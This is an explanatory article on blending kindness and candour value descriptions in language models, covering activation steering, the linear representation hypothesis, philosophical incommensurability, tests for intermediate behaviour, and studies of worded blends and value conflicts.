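# Blending natural-language value descriptions inside an AI model: does the midpoint mean anything?

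## What blending two value descriptions means, and where in a model it can be done

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. A developer can tell it what to care about or put first with a value description, which is a sentence or passage in ordinary language. Blending two value descriptions, which researchers also call interpolation, means picking a point between them, either in the wording or in the numbers the model computes from the wording. The aim is to give the model a value somewhere between the two described.

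Suppose a user asks the model for an opinion on a weak short story with little plot and stiff dialogue. If the developer's description is "protect people's feelings" (kindness), the model will probably praise the best paragraph and encourage the user to keep writing. If the description is "say exactly what you think" (candour), it will probably reply that the plot goes nowhere. Now suppose the developer sets the model halfway between the two. Ideally, it would write a tactful critique that still mentions the plot. But it might also contradict itself from one sentence to the next, write nonsense, or switch abruptly from pure praise to pure criticism at some point between the two descriptions. People can also mean several different things by an "intermediate" value. "Halfway" first needs a definition, which depends on how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

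### From prompt to reply

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then draws a word at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds "all" to the text and calculates again, and now "the" has a probability of 0.77. Repeating this process produces a whole reply.

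A prompt is the beginning of the text that the model continues. Models answer questions because their training text contained many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a likely continuation. A value description placed before the user's story works the same way, by making some continuations more likely and others less likely.

The program turns a prompt into probabilities in several steps. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that stands for it. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives about 50,000 possible tokens and about 768 numbers per embedding as typical sizes for a small model. Context doesn't affect the embeddings at this stage, so the token "kind" has the same embedding in "be kind" as in "what kind of story is this".

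The context comes in through the layers, of which a model may have dozens. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part transforms the list at each position by itself. Both add their results to the list already there, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

new list = old list + attention update + feed-forward update

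An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. After several layers, the activation at the last token of "say exactly what you think" can carry information about the whole instruction, not just the word "think".

The model converts its final activation into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If only three words were possible, say "lovely", "promising" and "flat", and their logits were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

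All these steps use another set of numbers, the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (weights and a related kind of number, biases) and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Unlike activations, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

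### The formula, and why steering is a blend

Embeddings, activations, probabilities and weights are all lists of numbers, so the same arithmetic applies to each of them. Call the kindness list a and the candour list b. The blend is

(1 − w)a + wb

where the blending weight w is a number from 0 to 1. At w = 0 the result is kindness alone and at w = 1 it is candour alone. These are the endpoints, and w = 0.5 gives the midpoint. With lists of only three numbers, let a = (2, 0, 1) and b = (0, 4, 1). The midpoint is then (1, 2, 1), and the point a quarter of the way along is (1.5, 1, 1).

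Multiplying out the brackets gives a − wa + wb, which is the same as

a + w(b − a)

This version of the formula starts at kindness and adds some fraction of the difference between candour and kindness. A large and mostly separate body of research, on activation steering, describes its methods in the same way. In activation steering, a developer leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is running. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the standard form as h + αv, where h is an activation, v is a steering vector and α is a multiplier. Replacing h with a, v with b − a and α with w gives the blending formula, so steering along the difference between two prompts' activations is the same operation as blending them.

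In practice the match is a little looser. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), early work took the difference between two opposing prompts, and later work averaged such differences over many examples to get a more stable direction. Developers then usually add this vector to the activations of some other prompt, such as the user's request for feedback. That moves the activations parallel to the line from kindness to candour, but not necessarily along it. Steering also allows multipliers outside the range from 0 to 1, which extrapolate. Starting from the kindness description, for example, a multiplier of 2 goes as far past the candour description as that description is from kindness.

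"Protect people's feelings" has three words and "say exactly what you think" has five, so their activations do not pair off one to one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a common solution, which is to take only the activation at the final token of each input.

### Five places to blend

The earliest place to blend two value descriptions is in their wording. The developer writes an instruction such as "give tact and frankness equal weight" and leaves the model to interpret it. This needs no access to the model's internals, but the weight w is now a phrase such as "equal weight" or "mostly", and there is no guarantee that the model will treat the phrase as a number.

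A developer can also blend the embeddings by averaging those of the two descriptions before the first layer, so every layer processes the mixture. A developer who blends activations runs the model on each description separately up to some layer, averages the results there, and runs the remaining layers on the average.

The developer can also blend the descriptions later in the model, at the output probabilities. The developer runs the model twice, once with each description, and averages the two probabilities for each possible next word. If "lovely" has a probability of 0.6 under kindness and 0.1 under candour, it has 0.35 at the midpoint. The program picks a word using the averaged probabilities, adds it to both texts and repeats.

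Blending the weights takes more preparation. The developer trains one copy of the model to give kind feedback and another to give candid feedback, then averages the two copies weight by weight. The resulting model needs no value description in its prompt.

Where the blending is done matters because a model's calculations are not linear, so a halfway input does not generally give a halfway output. For example, the midpoint of 0 and 4 is 2, and its square is 4, but the midpoint of their squares, 0 and 16, is 8. A model applies many nonlinear operations between the embeddings and the probabilities, so an even mix of the embeddings for kindness and candour may produce next-word probabilities far from the average of those each produces alone. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that even a fixed steering vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to and on the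 computation that follows.

### Why a blend might work

The main reason to think blending could work is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Researchers had earlier found that arithmetic on word embeddings could get from "king" to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the more general hypothesis that each feature of the input has its own direction, and that a network represents several features at once by adding their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), later named the two key properties "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling".

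If both hold, blending ought to work rather well. Course notes from Northeastern University express the strength of a concept as a dot product: multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the concept's direction d, and add up the results. For a blend this gives

((1 − w)a + wb) · d = (1 − w)(a · d) + w(b · d)

So if the kindness activation scores 2 for candour and the candour activation scores 10, the midpoint scores 6. Increasing w from 0 to 1 would raise the model's candour smoothly.

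Some theoretical work also addresses why networks would work this way. Elhage and colleagues note that the vast majority of a network's computation is linear, which makes linear representations a natural format for it. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, showed in a simplified mathematical model that the goal of predicting the next word and the usual training method together promote such representations.

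It is less clear how much of this carries over to kindness and candour. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it. Victor Veitch of the University of Chicago called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*

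The strong version, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, and the midpoint between two days on opposite sides is the circle's centre, which does not represent any day. The weak version is only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues list studies that report directions for honesty, sycophancy and political leaning, which are fairly closely related to candour and kindness. They also warn that evidence about one feature does not establish anything about another, or about the same feature in a different model. Jiang and colleagues' theoretical results apply only to a model's last layer, whereas steering for sentiment tends to work best in the middle layers.

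Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that the hypothesis is a family of claims, two of which matter here. The first is that a researcher can read a concept's strength off an activation with a dot product, as in the calculation above. The second is that moving from one concept to another always takes roughly the same shift, b − a ≈ v, whatever else the text is about. Steering relies on the second claim. The difference between kindness and candour, for example, has to be about the same for a bad short story as for a bad business plan. A successful dot product does not prove the second claim, or that adding the vector will change what the model writes.

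### Why it might not

The main reason for doubt is that language models learn from real text, and a blended list of numbers usually matches no text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) make this precise in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. Each prompt produces a single point in the space of activations at a given layer and position. That space is continuous, and nearly all of it consists of places that no prompt reaches, which Mishra and colleagues call holes.

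They prove that adding a steering vector built in the usual way, from the average activations of at least two prompts on each side, almost surely puts the model in a hole. The model lands on a point that some prompt reaches only if the vector equals the exact difference between two prompts' activations. In the blending formula, that is the case w = 1, where a + (b − a) is b, the candour description by itself. Even then, the match almost surely fails at the next token. By the same reasoning, nearly all the points strictly between the endpoints should be holes.

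That result is limited, because a point can match no prompt exactly and still lie so close to one that the later layers process the two alike. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. A model may also keep working when its input matches no text. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave several models embeddings partway between "apples" and "bananas". Those embeddings belong to no token in the vocabulary, but the models continued the sentence as if an ordinary noun stood there. Fruit is probably an easy case, though, because "apples" and "bananas" fit the same slot in a sentence and rarely conflict, while kindness and candour call for different replies to the same bad story.

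## What an intermediate value could be, and how to test for one

"Halfway between kindness and candour" can mean at least four things, and a blend may achieve one without the others. Suppose a developer sets the blending weight to 0.5, and a hundred users each show the model a weak short story.

The model might alternate between the two values. Fifty users might get only praise while fifty others are told that the plot goes nowhere, so the halfway value would exist only in the average. Averaging the output probabilities of two prompts can have roughly this effect.

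The model might instead score each possible reply separately for candour and kindness, then give the reply with the highest weighted total. All hundred users could then receive a tactful critique.

Alternatively, each value might apply in different cases. The model might be candid with a writer who is about to submit the story to a magazine, and kind to a ten-year-old who wrote it for a grandparent. Raising the blending weight would make the model candid in more cases, so at 0.8 it might be candid with every adult. Each reply would still be purely kind or purely candid, but which one would depend on the user's circumstances rather than on chance.

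The intermediate value could also be defined as whatever the model does when the developer describes the midpoint in words, such as "give tact and frankness equal weight". This definition doesn't require a theory of how values combine, but if the model misreads the instruction, the misreading becomes part of the definition.

If a judge rates candour from 0 to 10, a model whose replies alternate between 0 and 10 averages 5, and so does a model whose every reply rates 5. An experiment that reports only averages can't distinguish the two. To see the difference, the experimenter has to give the model the same story many times and look at each reply individually.

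Even people don't choose an exact midpoint between two values. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds on an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which participants chose what to say to someone whose cake or poem they had judged. Some aimed to be informative, some to be kind, and some to be both. Participants with both goals tended to describe a one-star cake as "not amazing", which spares the baker's feelings a little and still conveys the truth.

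The researchers then fitted a mathematical model to the choices. One parameter measures how much the speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind. It was 0.49 for the informative goal, 0.37 for the kind goal and 0.36 for both goals together, so the combined goal nearly matched the kind goal. Another parameter measures how much the speaker cares about giving that impression. It was 0.62, 0.44 and 0.54, in the same order, which puts the combined goal almost exactly halfway between the other two. Whether a blend counts as intermediate can therefore depend on what the experimenter measures.

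### A scored example

Of the four meanings, the weighted score is the easiest to work through with numbers. With the blending weight w as the weight on candour, a reply's total is

w × candour + (1 − w) × kindness

Suppose the model could reply to the short story with a blunt verdict, a reassuring falsehood ("I wouldn't change a word") or a tactful truth. The last row of the table shows a clumsier attempt at tact, which obscures the criticism and is still hurtful.

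| Reply | Candour | Kindness | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt verdict | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Reassuring falsehood | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tactful truth | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Clumsy tact | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The blunt verdict totals 10w, the falsehood totals 10(1 − w), and the tactful truth totals 7 at any weight. As the developer raises w from 0 to 1, the model therefore lies until w reaches 0.3, tells the truth tactfully until 0.7, and then gives the blunt verdict.

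If we replace the tactful truth with clumsy tact, its total is 4 at every weight. Clumsy tact never wins, because either the blunt verdict or the falsehood always totals at least 5. The model therefore jumps from falsehood to bluntness at w = 0.5. It is still following the weighted score perfectly, so a sudden switch is not by itself an artifact of blending.

Clumsy tact still has some value because it is kinder than the blunt verdict and more candid than the falsehood. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for choosing among trade-offs, uses the standard term "unsupported" for a compromise that no other option beats on every count but that no choice of weights selects. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows the same for a continuous range of options. Where the curve of best available trade-offs bends inward, toward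 worse scores, a weighted sum picks only the two extremes, but other scoring rules can still pick points in between.

One such rule is to judge each reply by its worse mark. The blunt verdict and the falsehood then score 0 and clumsy tact scores 4, so clumsy tact wins. A developer who sees the model jump from one endpoint to the other can't tell from the jump alone whether the blend failed, the available compromises were poor, or the model combines values by a rule that favours extremes.

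The random draw of words makes the switch gradual. Murthy and colleagues turn totals into probabilities with softmax, after multiplying each total by a constant that sets how strictly the speaker prefers the best option. With that constant at 1 and clumsy tact as the only compromise, the model at the midpoint gives the blunt verdict 42% of the time, the falsehood 42% and clumsy tact 16%. The blunt verdict rises to 79% at w = 0.6 and 94% at w = 0.7. Because the model mostly gives one of the two extremes at the midpoint, it can follow a weighted score and still appear to be choosing between them at random.

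### Whether every pair of values has a midpoint

The arithmetic assumes that candour and kindness can trade against each other at some rate. Some values don't seem to work this way.

Absolute rules are the clearest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes James Griffin's notion of "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. If "never lie" is absolute, no amount of comfort justifies a lie. A weight of 0.99 on candour and 0.01 on kindness still permits some lies. One point of candour then counts as much as 99 points of kindness, so a lie that loses one point of candour and gains 100 points of kindness is allowed. An absolute rule mixed with anything else is no longer absolute. Trumping doesn't require the values to be unmeasurable, though, since candour could have an exact score and still take priority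 every time.

A deeper difficulty is that two options may have no common scale. Philosophers call options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. The usual argument that such options are possible goes back to the 1950s and relies on small improvements. In Joseph Raz's version, a person has to choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

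The same reasoning applies to the short story, where the blunt verdict and the reassuring falsehood both total 5 at w = 0.5. If one useful remark about the dialogue raises the blunt verdict's candour to 10.1, its total becomes 5.05, making it the better reply by weighted score. Someone torn between honesty and comfort would probably still be undecided.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that this flaw is inherent in weighted scoring. A single total makes every pair of options either ranked or tied, so an agent that maximizes a total can never identify a choice as hard. Wang also points out that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between values. Kindness and candour are different kinds of value, but choosing between a kind reply and a candid one isn't always hard. Almost anyone would accept a slightly less polite reply if the alternative were a lie about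 a dangerous medicine. Wang's argument is about systems built to optimize explicit objectives, such as self-driving cars. Wang doubts that it carries over directly to language models, which Wang sees as playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more broadly that some conflicts between values can't be resolved without real loss, and that no weighting settles all of them. This is probably true, but it doesn't rule out a midpoint. The tactful truth in the table scores three points below one extreme on candour and three points below the other on kindness, and it is still recognizably between them.

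Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument proves. Some hold that one option really is better and that people just can't tell which. Others, most influentially John Broome, think "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so hard cases are borderline cases. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) proposes a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her main example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She also lists the comparison between a duty to keep promises and a requirement to avoid causing unnecessary pain, which is similar to comparing candour with kindness.

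She argues that such things are still comparable. Mozart was plainly more creative than some bad sculptor. A chain of slightly better sculptors connects that one to Michelangelo, and it would be odd if one small step along the chain made comparison with Mozart impossible. If she is right, a model can compare a blunt reply with a gentle one even when there is no exact exchange rate between the values.

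Raz's other argument is harder to answer because it concerns what it takes to hold a value at all. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month would normally be indignant. For Raz, refusing to compare the value of companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. By analogy, a critic who will lie whenever the writer looks sad enough may not be candid at all, rather than half-candid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

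Even if Raz is right, the model's behaviour can still vary by degree. It can mention the plot in 10, 50 or 90 replies out of a hundred, whatever we call the value behind them. Incommensurability itself can also be treated as a matter of degree. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) starts from the idea that several ways of weighting the considerations may be reasonable. One option is better than another if it ranks higher under all the reasonable weightings, and the two are incommensurable if their ranking depends on which weighting is used. If the first option ranks higher under nearly all of them, it is "almost better".

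Suppose that 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 are all reasonable weights on candour. The tactful truth beats the blunt verdict under the first four, since it wins whenever the weight, w, is below 0.7. If all five weights rise by 0.1, it wins under three, and if they rise by another 0.1, it wins under two. The preferred answer under each weighting switches abruptly, but the share of weightings that favour tact falls step by step. A developer could blend two values in this sense without claiming that any single weighting is correct.

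Hájek and Rabinowicz designed this proposal to solve a puzzle in population ethics. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) call it a step forward but think its solution to the puzzle has serious drawbacks. Wang suggests a similar mechanism for machines: give an agent several scoring rules with slightly different weights, let it act when they all agree, and treat disagreement as the sign of a hard choice. Wang presents this only as a concept and hasn't tested it.

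The developer doesn't have to settle the philosophy first. On one common view of rational choice, picking an option is justified as long as no alternative is better, so a tactful reply can be a sensible choice even if nobody can rank it against the blunt one. But experiments leave part of the question open. Wang argues that choices alone can't show whether an agent finds two options equal, is unsure about them, or finds them incommensurable. A model that praises half the stories and criticizes the other half may be in any of these states, or in none of them.

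### When a midpoint matters to the model

Philosophical doubts about midpoints concern pairs of values that people already struggle to compare. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask about pairs that no one would think of comparing. They discuss "xeno-representations", distinctions that a language model might use internally but for which humans have no adequate concept.

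They begin with love and hate, and people have words for what lies between, such as affection, ambivalence, indifference and dislike. Then they replace hate with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what systems of mathematics can't prove about themselves. Nobody has a ready answer to what is halfway between love and a theorem, but if a model stores each as a list of numbers, the blending formula still gives a midpoint.

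Pierucci and colleagues say the existence of a midpoint is "not itself interesting". Almost any division of a model's activation space is mathematically possible, and most correspond to nothing the model uses. A midpoint matters if it lies in a stable region, takes part in the model's later computation and changes the output in a systematic way. They imagine moving a model gradually from love towards Gödel and finding that its descriptions of relationships begin to focus on consistency and limitation, then on self-reference. If this happened smoothly and repeatedly, the in-between states would have a real function in the model, even though no human word describes it. The paper reports no such experiment.

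Kindness and candour as a pair are more like love and hate than like love and Gödel, because people have a word for combining them, "tact". Unlike love and hate, though, they aren't opposite ends of a single scale. A reply can be both kind and candid, like the tactful truth, or neither, like a sneering compliment. The space therefore has at least two dimensions, and tact may not lie on the straight line between the two descriptions.

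The conditions that Pierucci and colleagues set are also not enough to show a developer that a midpoint is an intermediate value. A midpoint could be stable, active in the computation and systematic in its effects, and still make the model discuss the story's punctuation. The blend would then have reached something the model uses, but not an intermediate value. An experimenter has to look at what the model writes to tell whether the midpoint is an intermediate value.

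### Eight tests for a blend

The easiest check is to run the model at each endpoint, where it should treat the short story exactly as it does under that description alone. Many methods can fail this check, even though the formula seems to guarantee a match, because they alter something else along the way, such as by keeping only the last token's activation or adding an averaged vector to a different prompt. If the endpoints have changed, we can't learn much about the two descriptions from the midpoint.

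Between the endpoints, candour should rise as w increases, without ever falling back. The rise doesn't have to be smooth, and in the scored example it happens in two jumps. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that stronger steering produced more of the trait for each of three personality traits, as judged by another language model. It left out every setting that raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, by more than 50%, so the result covers only the range in which the method still produced reasonably fluent text.

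The midpoint's behaviour should lie between that of the endpoints. If the model mentions the weak plot in 5 of 100 replies under kindness and in 95 under candour, the count at the midpoint should be between 5 and 95. Testers also need to read individual replies, because a model that merely alternates between the two endpoint behaviours would also produce an intermediate count.

Calibration is a stricter test. It requires the amount of change to match the setting, so that w = 0.25 gives about a quarter of the change. *Persona Dosing* (2026) tests steering this way. It requests trait scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, measures how far the model's replies miss each target, and counts how many of the targets a method can reach at all. The count matters because a developer can correct an uneven dial by measuring what each setting does and relabelling it, but relabelling doesn't help if the model jumps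 from 20 to 80 and no setting gives 40.

A blend can pass all these tests and still produce bad text, so coherence needs its own score. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting at bringing out personality traits, but average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. The steered models also often lost track of the user's request. *Persona Dosing* addresses this by picking the setting that brings out the trait most strongly while keeping coherence at 75 or more.

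Off-target effects are unintended changes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one of three methods for steering models towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. Steering towards honesty with the same method left the length roughly unchanged, and the other two methods didn't lengthen the compassionate replies. A judge who rates only compassion would miss this change, or might mistake the extra length for warmth.

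*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Trenton Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates poor calibration from off-target effects. It represents the starting text, the requested text and the model's text as points in a space with one dimension per attribute, each running from 0 to 1. Suppose a review starts at 0.2 for candour and 0.5 for length, and the developer wants candour at 0.6 with the same length. The model's text scores 0.5 for candour and 0.8 for length. Candour fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The text moved 0.3 in each dimension, or about 0.42 in a straight line. The change in length was unwanted, so the side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71.

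That second figure is about what their best model scored. They asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, slightly more formal or much longer, across 2,048 combinations of text and goal. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score, at 0.718. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects stayed high. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores may be out of date, but the calculation applies to any model and any way of blending.

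Another test compares the blended model's replies with those the same model writes without blending when told to "give tact and frankness equal weight." If the replies are similar, the blend probably corresponds to something the model also associates with that description. If they differ, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have misread the description or the blend may correspond to something other than the midpoint.

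Finally, the result should hold on new questions. An experimenter who tries many layers, strengths and stories will find some setting that looks intermediate by luck. *Persona Dosing* therefore chooses its settings on one group of questions and tests them on another. Pierucci and colleagues recommend the same separation, and also a comparison with random directions of the same size. If adding a random direction also makes the model hedge its praise, the hedging is a sign of general disruption rather than candour.

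## Asking for the blend in words

The simplest way to get a value between kindness and candour is to ask the model for it. The developer can use a degree word ("be slightly more candid"), a numbered level ("candour: 3 out of 5") or a percentage ("60% candour, 40% kindness"), or can put both descriptions in the prompt and let the model combine them. Blending embeddings or activations takes more work, so it is only worth doing if it achieves something that prompting can't.

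### Degree words

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested ten degree words on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The model controlled how an imaginary job divided its time between three tasks. Given an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", it set a new percentage for that task. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times at each of two temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly the program picks words; at 0, it takes the most probable word. The total was 6,620 runs, including those for a second set of prompts that stated the current percentage.

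At temperature 0, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50% in every run. "Moderately" had a median of 45%, lower than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated it as an instruction to keep things moderate. The five stronger words, from "considerably" to "drastically", had medians of 60%, 65% or 70%.

The Spearman correlation between the words' expected strength and the model's numbers was 0.845, where 1 would be a perfect match. This statistic compares only order, so it can be high even when several words have the same effect. Raising the temperature to 0.7 spread the answers out but hardly changed the pattern, with six medians and a correlation of 0.834.

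A word's effect also depended on the starting share. When the prompt gave the current share as 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones did. At 50%, the gap was 5 points, and at 75%, all ten words gave a median of 80%.

Near the upper limit, the model sometimes made no change. When innovation already took up 89% of the time, the five weakest words still produced a small increase in every run. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any run, and the model's typical explanation was that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" produced no change in 29 of 30 runs. "Drastically", which means nearly the same thing, raised the share in 28 of 30, to a median of 91.2%. Tabach suggests that the model takes "drastically" to mean "as much as possible", which it can still do when little room is left.

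A model's usual tone is a starting point too. If a model already mentions the weak plot in 90 of 100 replies, "be slightly more candid" may do very little, while the same words could have a large effect on a model that mentions it in only 10. It's less clear that the jumps near the limit would carry over, because amounts of candour don't have to add up to 100%.

The experiment covers one model and one task. It doesn't compare the model with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same. Tabach didn't include a prompt without a degree word, so 50% may be this model's default for any request for "more".

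### Numbered levels and percentages

Numbers avoid some of this vagueness. When Tabach asked for an exact percentage, the model set that percentage. But candour, unlike time, has no unit, so "60% candid" could mean that six sentences in ten are critical, that the model softens every criticism a little, or that 60 users in 100 get a blunt reply.

A developer can reduce the ambiguity by describing what each number means. *SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) did this for 16 personality traits, with a set of adjectives for each level from 1 to 5. For warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring" and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The prompt listed the adjectives, set one trait to a level, and asked questions such as "How often do you cheer people up?" The model answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all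 the time). GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 11,520 questions.

Compared with a model's answers when the prompt set no level, the scores were mostly lower at level 1, about the same at level 3 and higher at level 5. An older method, which describes a person with a strong version of the trait and gives no level, did much worse, lowering the score for the trait it was supposed to raise in 11 of 16 cases for Claude and 10 of 16 for Gemini. The two methods used different questionnaires, though, so the numbered levels may not explain the whole gap.

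A more serious problem with the test is that the model receives a number from 1 to 5 in the prompt and then answers with a number from 1 to 5. A model that just copied the number would pass without being any warmer to a user. Chittem and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaire answers may not capture deeper tendencies in behaviour. They also tested only levels 1, 3 and 5, so we don't know whether level 2 differs from level 1. Claude Haiku lost this kind of fine distinction in Tabach's experiment.

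Changing the chosen trait also changed others. For example, raising warmth lowered distrust and reserve. This matches how the traits go together in people, but it's still an off-target effect if the developer wanted a warm critic who remained sceptical. The prompt may have encouraged these shifts by mentioning that the change could affect other traits.

### Two values side by side

Murthy and colleagues adapted for language models the experiment in which people described a bad cake as "not amazing". They gave the same kinds of scenes to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and instructed them to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to balance the two. The model then chose one of eight remarks: four descriptions and their negations.

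By default, all three companies' models strongly favoured being informative over being kind. When told to balance the two, they aimed to appear more evenly divided between them. Instructions to pursue a single goal also worked, but they moved the models much further than they move people.

This is fairly good evidence that a worded blend can produce an intermediate value. But a model that only picks one of eight short remarks can't praise the cake in one sentence and condemn it in the next. The fitted parameters also summarize many choices, so a model that alternated between blunt and kind remarks might get a similar score.

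When models write freely, compromise seems less common. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing personas in one prompt, with equal standing and no rule for resolving conflicts. One of their eight pairs is close to kindness and candour. It combines a "supportive ally" who builds people's confidence with a "critical interlocutor" who looks for the weakest point in what they say.

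Across all eight pairs, 45% of responses followed one persona and dropped the other, and 30% combined them into a single position. Another 23% presented the two views separately, for example by praising the short story in one paragraph and criticizing it in the next. The remaining 2% declined or asked which persona to follow.

Many of the compromises were also lopsided. A judge model rated each response from −2 (entirely the first persona) to +2 (entirely the second), and 35% of the compromises were off the midpoint. With a second judge model, the figure was 54%, so it is uncertain. The lean was strongest when the model had to be both a buyer and a seller. Of those compromises, 62% favoured the buyer and 30% were in the middle.

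Users often can't tell that the model has made a choice. When Lee and colleagues asked models directly whether the two personas were compatible, 96% of responses mentioned a conflict or tension, but only half did when the models carried out an ordinary task. *ConInstruct* (2025), which tests models on conflicting requirements such as length and format, also reports that models, particularly proprietary ones, are good at detecting conflicts. Models therefore probably notice the conflict even when they don't mention it.

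The results depended considerably on how the blend was phrased. Presenting the personas as two separate identities made the model more likely to keep their views apart. Describing both sets of traits without naming the personas made it more likely to pick a side. On average, about 28% of responses would have to change category to turn the results for one phrasing into those for another. The figure was only about 3% for simple paraphrases, such as "A as well as B" instead of "both A and B".

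The order of the personas made little difference in this experiment. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of work on governing models through written instructions, reports that other research has found that order matters. It also lists several papers arguing that explicit priorities help keep behaviour consistent. A developer could add "when the two conflict, candour comes first", but the instruction would no longer describe a midpoint.

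Longer value descriptions don't necessarily make the result more predictable. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source models on 400 clinical dilemmas. The prompt included either one of three ethics documents or none. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2 on respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. A document based on World Health Organization guidance produced the best overall score for eight of the ten models. But it lowered Llama 3 8B's scores on all four criteria, and that model's overall score fell from 1.57 to 1.25.

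A shorter prompt built on "first, do no harm" had a different side effect on another model, OLMo 2 32B. The model's autonomy score fell from 1.70 to 1.55 and its justice score from 1.46 to 1.26, while its score for avoiding harm didn't improve. If a single description can have unintended effects like these, the endpoints of a blend need checking before anyone looks for a midpoint.

### Conflicts with values from training

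A value description also competes with the values the model learned in training. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 100 ordinary requests, each with and without an added instruction that went against commonly trained values. One request was to comfort a friend whose father had just died, and the added instruction was to be "excessively cheerful and playful". The same six models acted as judges, sorting the responses without being told which model had written them.

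Full compliance means that the model wrote what the prompt requested without comment. In compliance with a disavowal, it wrote the content but labelled it as satire or as an example of what not to do. Partial compliance left out or softened some of the content. In a refusal with an alternative, the model rejected the requested tone but offered something more appropriate, while a flat refusal offered nothing. These are the counts for the prompts with the added instruction:

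| Model | Full compliance | Compliance with a disavowal | Partial compliance | Refusal with an alternative | Flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 11 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46 | 30 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 17 | 1 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26 | 13 | 0 | 61 | 0 |
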